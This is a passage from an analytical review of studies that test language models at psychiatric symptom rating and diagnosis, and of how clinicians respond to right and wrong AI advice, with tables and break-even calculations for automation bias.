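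The 108 clinicians came from three German hospitals. Most (71%) were doctors training in psychiatry, and half of those who reported their experience had three years or less. They watched one or more of the videos and had 15 minutes after each to finish the form. The ten models read transcripts that did not describe the patient's behaviour. Each model rated every symptom three times, and the researchers took the majority answer. The table gives results for models that also received the AMDP definitions.

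| Symptoms rated correctly | Depression | Mania | Schizophrenia | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (average) | 79% | 68% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 76% | 60% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 87% | 72% | 58% | 72% |
| Average of the ten models | 70% | 65% | 50% | 61% |

GPT-5.1 did better than 64% of the clinicians overall, but its lead over their average was not statistically significant in any of the interviews after correction for multiple comparisons. The choice of model mattered more, since DeepSeek-R1 got only 49% of the ratings right. Some models also did worse when given the definitions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, fell from 84% to 68% on the depression interview.

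Lenz and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 for the main comparison after seeing how all ten models performed on the same three interviews, which they acknowledge probably overstates its accuracy. The clinicians' individual scores ranged from 36% to 89%, so whether GPT-5.1 would improve on a clinician depends heavily on the clinician.

GPT-5.1 also benefited from a vote among three attempts, while each clinician answered alone. The clinicians' most common rating for each symptom was wrong 69 times out of 300, compared with 84 for GPT-5.1. No clinic can ask 40 clinicians to rate one patient, but the result suggests that many of the individual clinicians' errors were inconsistencies that their colleagues did not share.

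### Two kinds of mistake

Lenz and colleagues' error counts, when regrouped, only partly support their description of clinicians as too ready to infer symptoms and GPT-5.1 as too cautious.

| Error | Clinicians' most common rating | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated present or absent when the experts chose "not assessable" | 44 | 33 |
| Rated "not assessable" when the experts chose present or absent | 5 | 37 |
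| Rated present when absent | 14 | 9 |
| Rated absent when present | 6 | 5 |
| Total errors in 300 ratings | 69 | 84 |

GPT-5.1 was much more likely than the clinicians to give no definite answer when the experts gave one. But it gave a definite answer 33 times when the experts thought the interview did not support one, not far below the clinicians' 44. A clinician who assumed that the model never gives a definite answer without enough evidence would miss these errors.

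Nobody has established whether Ms A needed less sleep during the week her sister remembers, so the correct rating is "not assessable". A clinician who rates the symptom as present may have assumed it because it usually occurs in hypomania. An assistant is somewhat less likely to do this, but it may also report that information is missing when it isn't, and lead the clinician to repeat questions Ms A has already answered.

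The researchers then simulated using GPT-5.1 to settle disagreements between clinicians. They formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had rated the same video. Paired clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of ratings. For those ratings, the researchers compared three ways to settle the disagreement: choosing between the two clinicians at random, using the rating of a board-certified clinician who had watched the video, and using GPT-5.1's rating.

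| Disputed ratings settled correctly | Depression | Mania | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42% | 46% | 41% |
| Board-certified clinician | 63% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 71% | 52% |

GPT-5.1 did slightly better than the board-certified clinicians on depression and mania and worse on schizophrenia. This is encouraging for a service that can't find another psychiatrist, but random choice is a weak comparison, because in practice two clinicians would discuss the patient or watch the video again. The board-certified group had only nine raters for depression, eight for mania and three for schizophrenia. The procedure also couldn't correct a wrong rating that both clinicians agreed on.

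The study can't show whether better symptom ratings would lead to better diagnoses. Its score weights all 100 symptoms equally, but a single symptom might decide between Ms A's candidate diagnoses. It also used only three interviews, all with the same performer, so it can't separate the difficulty of schizophrenia from the difficulty of that particular interview. Most of the clinicians were early in their careers, and a more experienced group might have done better.

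### What a transcript leaves out

Nine of the 100 AMDP symptoms, including restlessness, mannerisms and blunted affect (reduced emotional expression), depend on watching the patient. Across the three interviews, GPT-5.1 gave these symptoms 27 ratings, 17 of which were "not assessable". This was sensible, since it had only a transcript. The clinicians' most common rating was never "not assessable" for any of these symptoms.

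In the schizophrenia interview, GPT-5.1 got all nine of these symptoms wrong. Leaving them out raised its accuracy from 60% to 66% for schizophrenia, from 76% to 81% for mania, and from 81% to 85% for depression. Missing observations therefore explain some of its errors, but about a third of its remaining schizophrenia ratings were wrong. The clinicians, who could see the patient, also found the schizophrenia interview hardest.

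Researchers at UTHealth Houston and Yale are trying to close this gap with a system that analyses video. According to the Polish technology site GeekWeek, it uses Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes sound and images as well as text, to assess a patient's words, tone of voice and behaviour. The researchers tested it on recordings of people acting out schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and bipolar disorder. Both the system and teams of psychiatrists rated ten aspects of mental state, including mood, speech and delusions.

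GeekWeek reports that the system's overall diagnostic assessment was close to the psychiatrists', although it made mistakes about appearance and subtle movements. Transcripts also leave out such details, so adding video has not yet removed the clinician's advantage. The report gives no accuracy figures or number of recordings, so readers cannot tell how close the assessments were. Lenz and colleagues are more sceptical of this approach, arguing that current models cannot yet follow behaviour over time well enough for psychiatric assessment.

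*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in a simulation of whole psychiatric appointments. The researchers built virtual patients from 1,193 real records covering 76 disorders, and had language models interview, examine and diagnose them and plan their treatment. The strongest model scored 37 percentage points below clinicians on what the researchers call objective psychiatric competence. Assessing the patient's mental state was one of the main weaknesses. A virtual patient can't show every sign that a real one would, so this result doesn't directly measure how a model would perform in a clinic.

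### Diagnosing from real hospital notes

The largest test of diagnosis itself used the records of 9,923 psychiatric inpatients at six centres in China. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, gave three models psychiatrists' admission notes, which included the patient's complaint, history and mental state, and asked for the most likely diagnosis. The reference standard was the discharge diagnosis, which a senior doctor had confirmed.

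GPT-4 matched the discharge diagnosis exactly in 71.7% of cases, GLM-4-Plus in 69.3% and GPT-3.5 in 68.8%. In another 16% of cases GPT-4 came close, for example by answering "mood disorder" for a manic episode, and in 12% it was wrong. The researchers ran these models in January 2025, when they were already old, so newer ones might do better on the same notes.

GPT-4's accuracy varied with the patient's age and disorder. It was right for 79% of patients aged 60 or over but only 61% of those aged 17 or under. Sun and colleagues suggest that older patients have longer, better documented histories and more stable symptoms. GPT-4 was right for 77% of patients with schizophrenia and related disorders and 75% of those with mood disorders, but only 45% of those with behavioural and emotional disorders that begin in childhood. The average of 72% would therefore be a poor guide for a service that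 mostly sees teenagers.

For rare disorders, the problem was instead overdiagnosis. GPT-4 recognised all eight patients in the group of developmental disorders that includes autism, but fewer than a third of the patients it placed in that group belonged there. Most of the patients it misplaced had behavioural disorders.

A psychiatrist had already interviewed the patient and decided what to record in the notes, so the 71.7% measures how well GPT-4 used a psychiatrist's work. The researchers removed the names of admission diagnoses from the notes but left in drug names. Lithium suggests bipolar disorder and clozapine suggests schizophrenia, so the model could sometimes have inferred an earlier doctor's diagnosis instead of making its own. Sun and colleagues checked some cases and found no consistent pattern of giveaway phrases, but they accept that these two drugs may have inflated the results.

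They also excluded 2,896 records that were incomplete or had no clear diagnosis. This made the answers easier to score but removed many of the patients a clinician would most want help with, and Ms A could easily have been one of them. Pairs of psychiatrists scored the models' answers with a kappa of 0.82, which measures their agreement on whether an answer matched the discharge diagnosis, not whether that diagnosis was right.

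No clinicians diagnosed the patients from the same notes, so the study doesn't show whether the models were better or worse than a psychiatrist with the same information.

### Too many diagnoses

Sun and colleagues asked for one diagnosis per patient, but models tend to give too many when they are allowed several. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (2026), Sarma, Hanss and colleagues tested this at the University of California, San Francisco, using 106 vignettes from a book of DSM-5-TR teaching cases. The reference standard was the book's 163 diagnoses for these vignettes.

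The researchers measured sensitivity, the share of the book's diagnoses that a model found, and positive predictive value, the share of the model's diagnoses that were also in the book. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 257 diagnoses, of which 124 matched the book. OpenAI's o3-pro, which generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, listed 183, of which 135 matched. Averaged over the vignettes, o3-pro had a sensitivity of 82% and a positive predictive value of 76%, compared with 77% and 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

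As a further check, the team showed the model two of its own diagnoses at a time and asked whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the other better. This removed 54 wrong diagnoses and only three right ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash's lists, but eight wrong and nine right ones from o3-pro's. The check is clearly worthwhile for a model that overdiagnoses heavily, but its benefit is doubtful for the best model.

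An earlier study by the same group, *Integrating Expert Knowledge into Large Language Models Improves Performance for Psychiatric Reasoning*, used experts' reasoning instead. The researchers adapted decision trees from a DSM-5-TR handbook, which set out the questions a clinician should ask to tell similar disorders apart. When simply asked for diagnoses, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 77.6% and a positive predictive value of 43.3%, so more than half of its diagnoses were wrong by the book's standard. With the decision trees, positive predictive value rose to 65.3% and sensitivity fell to 71.8%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

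Whether a model has overdiagnosed depends partly on the standard used to judge it. If Ms A drinks heavily and is depressed, one author might record a substance-induced disorder, another might record depression and an alcohol use disorder, and a model that listed all three would be wrong by either standard. But one vignette in the UCSF study described a person with no disorder, and every model diagnosed at least one.

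Textbook cases also give models an advantage because they are written to teach a diagnosis. They include the facts that support it and leave out much of the irrelevant detail in a real patient's history. The book may also have been in the models' training data, although no model could reproduce a sentence of it when the researchers tested them. Neither UCSF study compared the models with clinicians.

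*Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot ("CapyEngine") for Mental Disorders* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4o with three clinicians on 35 questions from licensing exams. ChatGPT-4o included the right answer among its top five or top ten diagnoses significantly more often than the clinicians did. Its advantage disappeared when only the first diagnosis counted, and the clinicians may have been slightly better. The sample is very small, and one of the clinicians was still a trainee, but the result fits the UCSF findings that the models were good at listing possible diagnoses and less good at choosing among them.

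An exam used as a reference standard can also contain outdated diagnoses. One of the questions included "ego-dystonic homosexuality" among its incorrect options, a diagnosis that the American Psychiatric Association dropped from the DSM in 1987.

### When experts disagree with the standard

*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) compared models and clinicians on personality disorders, which are lasting patterns of thinking and relating to others that cause serious difficulty. Six psychiatrists and psychotherapists, with an average of 18.5 years of experience, read transcripts of seven people in Poland telling their life stories. Three had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions, relationships and sense of self. Three had narcissistic personality disorder, and one was healthy. Sixteen models, including variants of the same model with different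 settings, processed each transcript three times.

The reference diagnoses were made with unusual care. Clinicians diagnosed each patient in outpatient care and confirmed the diagnosis in hospital, and two psychiatrists and two psychologists agreed on it. Yet the six experts who had only the transcripts barely agreed with one another (multi-rater kappa = 0.11). On average, they matched the reference diagnosis in 3.6 of the seven cases, or 51%.

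Twelve of the sixteen models and variants scored 57%, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 71%. Their accuracy varied widely by diagnosis. The models identified borderline personality disorder in 98% of attempts, compared with 67% for the experts, but sometimes diagnosed it in people who didn't have it, which the experts never did. They identified narcissistic personality disorder in only five of 144 attempts, all five by two Gemini models, while the experts did so in six of 18. A model would score 57% if it recognised all the borderline patients and the healthy person but missed every narcissistic patient.

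Drożdż and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid the word "narcissism" because it sounds like a moral judgement. They didn't test this, and with only three narcissistic patients, the reason could be something particular to those patients' stories. The models' overall accuracy also depended heavily on the mix of patients, and would have looked excellent with a few more borderline patients or very poor with more narcissistic ones.

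The experts' low agreement suggests that a life story alone was not enough for a reliable diagnosis. It doesn't prove that the standard was wrong, because the experts lacked the interviews, records and hospital observation that the original clinicians had. The models' higher scores may mean that they used the text better, but a model can also match the standard by giving the more common label in uncertain cases.

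### The same symptoms in different patients

Researchers can detect one kind of error without knowing the correct diagnosis. If two patients have identical symptoms and differ only in race or sex, a difference in their diagnoses needs some justification. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) used this approach with 1,152 invented vignettes. Each gave the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, age, income, command of English and place of residence, then described eating problems that stayed the same when those details changed.

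Half of the vignettes described clear cases of anorexia nervosa, in which a person restricts food and fears gaining weight despite being dangerously thin. The ten model versions diagnosed it almost every time, whoever the patient was. The other half were ambiguous. One described a patient who had lost weight, had a poor appetite and had withdrawn socially, but who denied being preoccupied with food or weight, so depression was a reasonable diagnosis.

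In the ambiguous vignettes, the models diagnosed major depressive disorder in 25% of cases when the patient was White, 62% when the patient was Black and 71% when the patient was Latine (a gender-neutral term for people of Latin American origin). All ten models diagnosed depression more readily in Black patients than in White patients. The models diagnosed anorexia in 46% of Asian patients and 25% of White patients.

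According to the paper's abstract, Black patients were over six times more likely than White patients to receive a diagnosis of depression. That figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in likelihood when an outcome is common. Based on the percentages, Black patients were about two and a half times as likely to receive the diagnosis, which is still a very large effect for one word in a description.

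Overall, the models diagnosed anorexia more often in men than in women, whereas clinicians are usually thought to overlook it in men. But the models diagnosed it in only seven of 720 cases for Latine men, compared with 99 of 720 for Latine women. Checking for bias by sex and ethnicity separately would have hidden this difference.

These results also show why agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right. The ten versions agreed most about Latine patients (kappa 0.48) and least about Asian patients (0.13). They may have agreed about Latine patients partly because they shared a tendency to diagnose these patients with depression.

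The researchers chose old models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, because the public and low-budget services use them. They also allowed only one diagnosis with no explanation, so the answers could not express uncertainty. A newer model might be less biased if its answers could include requests for more information. No clinicians judged the vignettes, so the study can't show whether replacing clinicians with these models would make diagnosis more or less fair.

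### What this means for each arrangement

In the advisory arrangement, the assistant seems most useful for suggesting possible diagnoses and pointing out missing facts. The clinician should treat its list as questions to ask, since many of the suggestions may be wrong. For Ms A, a list of three diagnoses with the missing fact beside each would be more useful than a single answer. But the clinician can't assume that whatever the assistant doesn't flag is settled, because GPT-5.1 also gave definite ratings when it lacked the evidence.

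A second-opinion service could ask the clinician and the assistant to separately rate the main symptoms and name a diagnosis. If they disagree about a symptom, the clinician knows what to ask about next, which is harder to work out when they disagree only about the diagnosis. The service should also judge any disagreement against how often its own psychiatrists disagree with each other. They often disagree about major depression, so a conflicting answer from the assistant there is weak evidence that either the assistant or the clinician is wrong.

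Allocation has the least support. Testing it requires a study in which clinicians and an assistant diagnose the same real patients, with enough patients of each type and a standard independent of those clinicians. Sun and colleagues had real patients but no clinicians for comparison, Lenz and colleagues had clinicians but no diagnoses, and Drożdż and colleagues had both but only seven people. The newest models in those three studies date from late 2025. PsyCIDRA ran on a more recent model and still often differed from the experts, so a newer model doesn't remove the need for such a study.

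Before assigning any group of patients to an assistant, a service could at least repeat McCalla and colleagues' test. It could change only Ms A's ethnicity or sex in a copy of her notes and rerun the case several times. If the diagnosis changed, the service would have a reason not to let the assistant decide, even if nobody yet knew which diagnosis was correct.

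## How clinicians respond to right and wrong advice

An assistant that is usually right can still make diagnosis worse if clinicians follow its mistakes and ignore its good suggestions. Researchers test this by giving clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong, often deliberately so. The experiments in psychiatry mostly concern treatment or referral, and the experiments with language-model assistants come from general medicine.

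### When advice does more good than harm

The accuracy of a clinician who receives advice has two parts, one for the cases in which the advice is right and one for the cases in which it is wrong:

**accuracy with advice = r × R + (1 − r) × W**

Here r is the share of cases in which the assistant is right, R is the clinician's accuracy after right advice, and W is the clinician's accuracy after wrong advice. If U is the clinician's accuracy without any advice, the assistant helps only when the result is higher than U. Solving for r gives the break-even point:

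**r > (U − W) / (R − W)**

Suppose a psychiatrist diagnoses 70% of patients correctly unaided, 85% after right advice and 45% after wrong advice. Right advice adds 15 percentage points and wrong advice takes away 25, so the assistant improves the psychiatrist's accuracy only if it is right in more than 62.5% of cases (25/40). With an assistant that is right 60% of the time, the psychiatrist would diagnose 69% of patients correctly, slightly fewer than without it. With one that is right 80% of the time, the psychiatrist would diagnose 77% correctly.

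The formula holds R and W fixed, but they may change as the assistant improves. A clinician who has watched an assistant give good answers for months has less reason to check the next one. Suppose a new version is right in 80% of cases instead of 70%, but the psychiatrist checks it less and W falls from 45% to 20%. Overall accuracy would then drop from 73% to 72%.

The formula also uses one figure for unaided accuracy for all cases, but a history that misleads the assistant will often mislead the clinician too. W would therefore be low on those cases even if the clinician had never seen the advice. A fair experiment measures unaided accuracy separately on the cases the assistant gets right and the cases it gets wrong.

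### Wrong advice in psychiatry

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians in the United States, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients with major depression. Each clinician answered 17 questions, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation said to come from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong.

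Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to poor ones. On this scale, the clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 after a right recommendation and 0.299 after a wrong one. Only the drop after wrong advice was statistically significant. Across all the questions with advice, they averaged 0.356, almost the same as without it.

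With these scores, the formula gives a break-even point of about 68%. The recommendations were right 67% of the time, which explains why nothing changed overall. But the break-even point is very uncertain because the small benefit of right advice could be due to chance. If right advice did not help at all, even a very accurate model would do some harm.

The clinicians were about as confident after wrong advice (3.62 on a five-point scale) as they were without advice (3.67), so a colleague reading the notes could not have detected the error from their confidence.

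*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, came closer to testing diagnosis. Its tool, ADIS, is a prediction model that labels each sentence in a child's notes that describes one of the seven DSM-5 criteria for autism. It then counts the criteria and suggests whether the child has autism. The clinician sees the notes with the labelled sentences underlined and can move a slider to make the labelling stricter or more lenient.

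The participants were medical students, doctors in training and practising clinicians, recruited through the University of Arizona and the University of California, San Diego. Each read the real, anonymised records of four children, using ADIS for two of them, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. The researchers chose eight records, including two on which ADIS was wrong, and did not tell participants which two.

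Participants made the right decision 67% of the time without ADIS and 57% of the time with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper reports percentages for each group along with the number of decisions, which together give these counts:

| Right decisions | Training not completed | Training completed |
|---|---|---|
| Without ADIS | 13 of 20 (65%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| ADIS right | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
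| ADIS wrong | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Leroy and colleagues found a significant interaction between training and whether ADIS was right (p = 0.031). They conclude that trainees are especially prone to automation bias, while experienced clinicians may be so sceptical that they ignore good advice.

The abstract reports that trainees had "0% accuracy when ADIS was wrong", but this figure comes from only four decisions. If the two records were hard enough that an unaided trainee would get them right half the time, all four trainees would be wrong about once in 16 such experiments, even without ADIS. At their unaided average of 65%, this would happen about once in 67. ADIS probably did mislead some of them, but four decisions are too few to show how many, or whether trainees depend completely on the tool. The evidence that experienced clinicians resist good advice is even weaker, because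 if one more of them had been wrong when ADIS was, they would have scored lower after wrong advice than after right advice.

The researchers had meant to remove every mention of the diagnosis, but in one of the two records on which ADIS was wrong, they left in a sentence stating that the child, whom they called River, had autism. ADIS suggested that River did not have autism. Four of the six participants who saw this suggestion made the wrong decision, but so did three of the six who read the notes without ADIS. Some participants evidently missed or disregarded the sentence even without ADIS, so careless reading may account for some of what looks like automation bias.

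The study also scored referral decisions against an expert's diagnosis, but a clinician can reasonably refer a child who turns out not to have autism, since the evaluation is meant to find that out. The paper also reports 22 participants in one place and 21 in others, though only 21 fits the total of 84 decisions.

Participants felt somewhat more confident with ADIS than without it (1.33 against 1.09 on a scale from 0 to 2, p = 0.058). They were no less confident when ADIS was wrong (1.40) than when it was right (1.31). In both psychiatric experiments, clinicians' confidence was of little use for detecting mistakes.

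### Wrong advice in general medicine

The trial Sánchez cites on doctors with 20 hours of AI training tested a language model directly. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six vignettes in the summer of 2025. All could choose to consult diagnostic suggestions from GPT-4o. One group received the suggestions unaltered, while the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

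Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' diagnoses, evidence and next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with some wrong advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three vignettes on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with some wrong advice averaged about 62% on the other three, where their advice was wrong.

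The effect is large given that the physicians were free to ignore the suggestions. A summary in NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted them. The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether an assistant that makes such errors is worse than no assistant.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who proposed the four zones for dividing diagnostic work, object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source, since a physician may also do worse after a wrong suggestion from a colleague. To show that people trust a machine too much because it is a machine, researchers have to test the same wrong advice labeled as coming from a machine and as coming from a person.

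One such experiment supports the objection. Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, describe a study in which researchers gave physicians diagnostic advice that radiologists had written, and told them it came from either AI or human experts. Among the physicians who were radiologists themselves, almost a third followed the advice every time it was wrong, whichever label it had.

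The objection matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the risk. If a clinician accepts a wrong diagnosis of major depression for Ms A, she gets the wrong treatment whether the clinician trusted the assistant as a machine or as they would a colleague. But a label saying "AI-generated, may contain errors" will achieve little if clinicians are just as easily misled by people. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests one possible remedy in 72 physicians with AI training.

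Sánchez also describes an experiment with much larger effects, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience therefore gave some protection, as Leroy and colleagues suspected, but even very experienced radiologists' accuracy was more than 35 percentage points lower when the suggestion was wrong.

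These figures may partly reflect harder images, because the radiologists did not rate the same mammograms without advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with virtual patients, which GPT-4o played from written, non-psychiatric cases chosen to be difficult. In 140 of the 260 consultations, the doctor could see suggestions from an assistant that ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. In the other 120, the assistant listened and produced suggestions, but the doctor never saw them.

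When doctors could see the assistant's main suggestion and it was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the suggestions were hidden, doctors still made the same mistake as the assistant in 19 of 47 cases (40%). Much of the apparent copying therefore came from cases that misled both doctors and the assistant, rather than from automation bias. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −3 to 37, P = 0.09). The trial was too small to rule out either a negligible effect or a serious one.

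The assistant helped overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it, after adjustment. Their first diagnosis was correct in 57% with it and 48% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors working alone could not use reference books or websites, so the benefit over normal practice may be smaller. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

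Cusacovich and colleagues report that the assistant helped most with the hardest cases, raising accuracy by 44 points, but lowered accuracy by 8 points on the easiest. The comparison is biased, which limits its use as a guide to when clinicians should open the assistant. The researchers defined a case as hard if the doctors without the assistant had done badly on it. Some of those doctors were unlucky, and another group would have done better on the same cases even without help. The same problem affects the finding that the weakest doctors gained most. The researchers treat both results as ideas for further study.

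### How accurate an assistant has to be

The break-even point also equals the loss from wrong advice divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from right advice. This ratio can be compared across experiments that used different scales.

The calculation for the Madrid trial assumes that a doctor's first diagnosis was correct whenever it matched a correct suggestion. Under this assumption, when the assistant was right, doctors were correct 82% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 64% if they did not. When the assistant was wrong, they were correct 12% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 30% if they did not.

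The radiography figures come from *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025), which compared readers' answers before and after AI feedback on the same examinations.

| Task and participants | Gain from right advice (points) | Loss from wrong advice (points) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an antidepressant, mostly psychiatrists (Jacobs and colleagues) | 2.7 | 5.8 | 68% |
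| Autism referral, trainees (Leroy and colleagues) | 3.8 | 65 | 95% |
| Autism referral, trained clinicians (Leroy and colleagues) | −12 | 1.5 | None |
| First diagnosis, family doctors (Cusacovich and colleagues) | 18 | 18 | 51% |
| Reading X-rays, all participants (radiography) | 13.4 | 4.8 | 26% |
| Reading X-rays, students (radiography) | 13.0 | 9.6 | 42% |

Trained clinicians have no break-even point because they did worse with ADIS than without it, even when its advice was right. With so few decisions, this probably reflects chance and the difficulty of particular records. The 95% figure for trainees depends on the same four decisions as before. Neither result is a good reason to choose or reject an assistant.

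The low figures for radiography also need caution, because readers would soon notice that an AI system was wrong three times out of four and stop listening to it, which would change both the gain and the loss. A break-even point is most reliable when it is close to the accuracy of the advice participants actually received, as it was in the study by Jacobs and colleagues.

The more dependable rows still show that accuracy alone doesn't determine how much an assistant helps. One that is 70% accurate would clearly help the family doctors in Madrid but barely help the clinicians choosing antidepressants. Before introducing an assistant, a service could measure how much its own clinicians gain from right suggestions and lose from wrong ones. It could give them past cases, some with right suggestions and some with wrong ones, and have another group judge the same cases without help. The reference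 standard would again be the weak point, since psychiatrists may disagree about which suggestions were wrong.

### When clinicians reject advice

Automation bias gets more attention than under-reliance, but a clinician who dismisses a correct suggestion also leaves the patient with a wrong diagnosis. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Stanford studied how often physicians change their minds. They gave 420 primary care physicians a hypothetical patient with symptoms of either depression or ADHD. The physicians first said whether the patient was a good candidate for an SSRI or for an ADHD referral. They then saw a randomly assigned AI recommendation for or against the SSRI or referral and made a final decision.

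According to the paper, two-thirds of the physicians who were against treatment changed their decision when the AI recommended it, compared with 22% of those who favoured treatment when the AI advised against it. The published odds ratios and confidence intervals imply the following counts:

| First view | AI recommendation | Changed their decision |
|---|---|---|
| Against treatment | For | 20 of 30 (67%) |
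| Against treatment | Against | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| For treatment | Against | 39 of 181 (22%) |
| For treatment | For | 8 of 176 (5%) |

The two-thirds figure therefore applies to 30 of the 420 physicians. In both directions combined, the AI contradicted 211 physicians, and 59 of them (28%) changed their decision. Some physicians also changed their decision when the AI agreed with them. This was most common among those who had decided against treatment, which suggests that a second look alone made physicians more willing to treat.

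Even allowing for this, physicians were more easily swayed by advice to treat than by advice not to treat. Ryan and colleagues suggest that declining a recommended treatment may feel like the riskier choice. The recommended step was also fairly safe in both scenarios, so physicians might resist more if an assistant recommended an antipsychotic.

Physicians were not always aware of the effect, or did not admit to it. Of those who opposed treatment and received a recommendation for it, 67% changed their decision, but only 27% said they would have decided differently without the AI. Among those who favoured treatment and received advice against it, the figures were much closer, at 22% and 27%. A service that asked clinicians whether the assistant had influenced them would therefore get unreliable answers.

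The vignettes had no correct answer, so the 152 physicians who kept their original decisions may have been right. Maslej and colleagues did compare reactions to right and wrong advice, though they asked psychiatrists to rate the advice rather than act on it. Their 83 participants worked at Canadian hospitals, and 48 were in training. They read notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression, each with a summary and a treatment recommendation. Half were told that AI had produced this material and half that the patient's own psychiatrist had written it, although the wording was identical.

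Psychiatrists distinguished well between right and wrong recommendations, rating right ones 3.37 out of five on average and wrong ones 1.80. But they rated right recommendations 3.61 when they believed a psychiatrist had written them and 3.13 when they believed AI had. For wrong recommendations, the label made almost no difference (1.86 and 1.75). They also preferred summaries labelled as a psychiatrist's, whether or not those summaries included the important facts.

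This looks like the worst kind of scepticism, because it lowers trust in good advice without making bad advice easier to spot. But the evidence is not firm. The test of whether the label affected ratings of right recommendations more than wrong ones was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Ratings of wrong recommendations were also already close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for the AI label to lower them.

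Preferring the psychiatrist's advice may have been reasonable, because the human source was the psychiatrist treating the patient, who would know things that were not in the notes. A fairer test would have compared AI with a psychiatrist who had only read the notes. The experiment also took place before most psychiatrists had used a good language model, so their opinions may have changed since.

Clinicians can be misled by wrong advice even when they rate it lower than right advice. Participants in the study by Jacobs and colleagues rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones, yet chose worse drugs after seeing them. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, participants also trusted wrong recommendations less on average but accepted half of them. The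 paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice, right or wrong, when judging images, perhaps because the task was in their own specialty.

The antidepressant experiment also shows signs of under-reliance. A clinician who had chosen the recommended drug every time would have scored 0.667, nearly twice the average. Clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose it only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all. Scores fell slightly as familiarity rose, but they should have risen if the familiar clinicians had been rejecting mainly the wrong recommendations.

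Part of this may reflect disagreement about which answer should count as correct. Each recommendation came at the top of a list of five drugs, and the experts considered all the options reasonable except the wrong ones that the researchers had inserted. A psychiatrist who chose the third drug on the list over the first might have had a sensible preference and still lost half a point. This makes it hard to tell under-reliance from a defensible difference of opinion.

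### Whether the two together beat the better one

An assistant can help clinicians without achieving complementarity, where the two together do better than either alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) call this "synergy" and use "augmentation" for cases where people with AI do better than people alone. Their meta-analysis found no synergy on average.

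The break-even formula helps to explain why complementarity is rare. For the clinician with advice to beat the assistant alone, r × R + (1 − r) × W has to be higher than r, which means:

**r < W / (W + 1 − R)**

For the psychiatrist who is right after 85% of right suggestions and 45% of wrong ones, the lower limit is 62.5% and the upper limit is 75%. If the assistant's accuracy is below this range, the psychiatrist would do better alone, and if it is above the range, the assistant would. The largest gain from working together is only three percentage points, which occurs when each is right 70% of the time alone.

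Better trust calibration widens the range of assistant accuracy in which the psychiatrist and assistant together beat either alone, and does so far more than a better model could. If the psychiatrist diagnosed correctly after 95% of correct suggestions and 60% of wrong ones, that range would run from 29% to 92%. But as models improve, they leave fewer mistakes for the clinician to correct, so the upper limit is likely to matter more.

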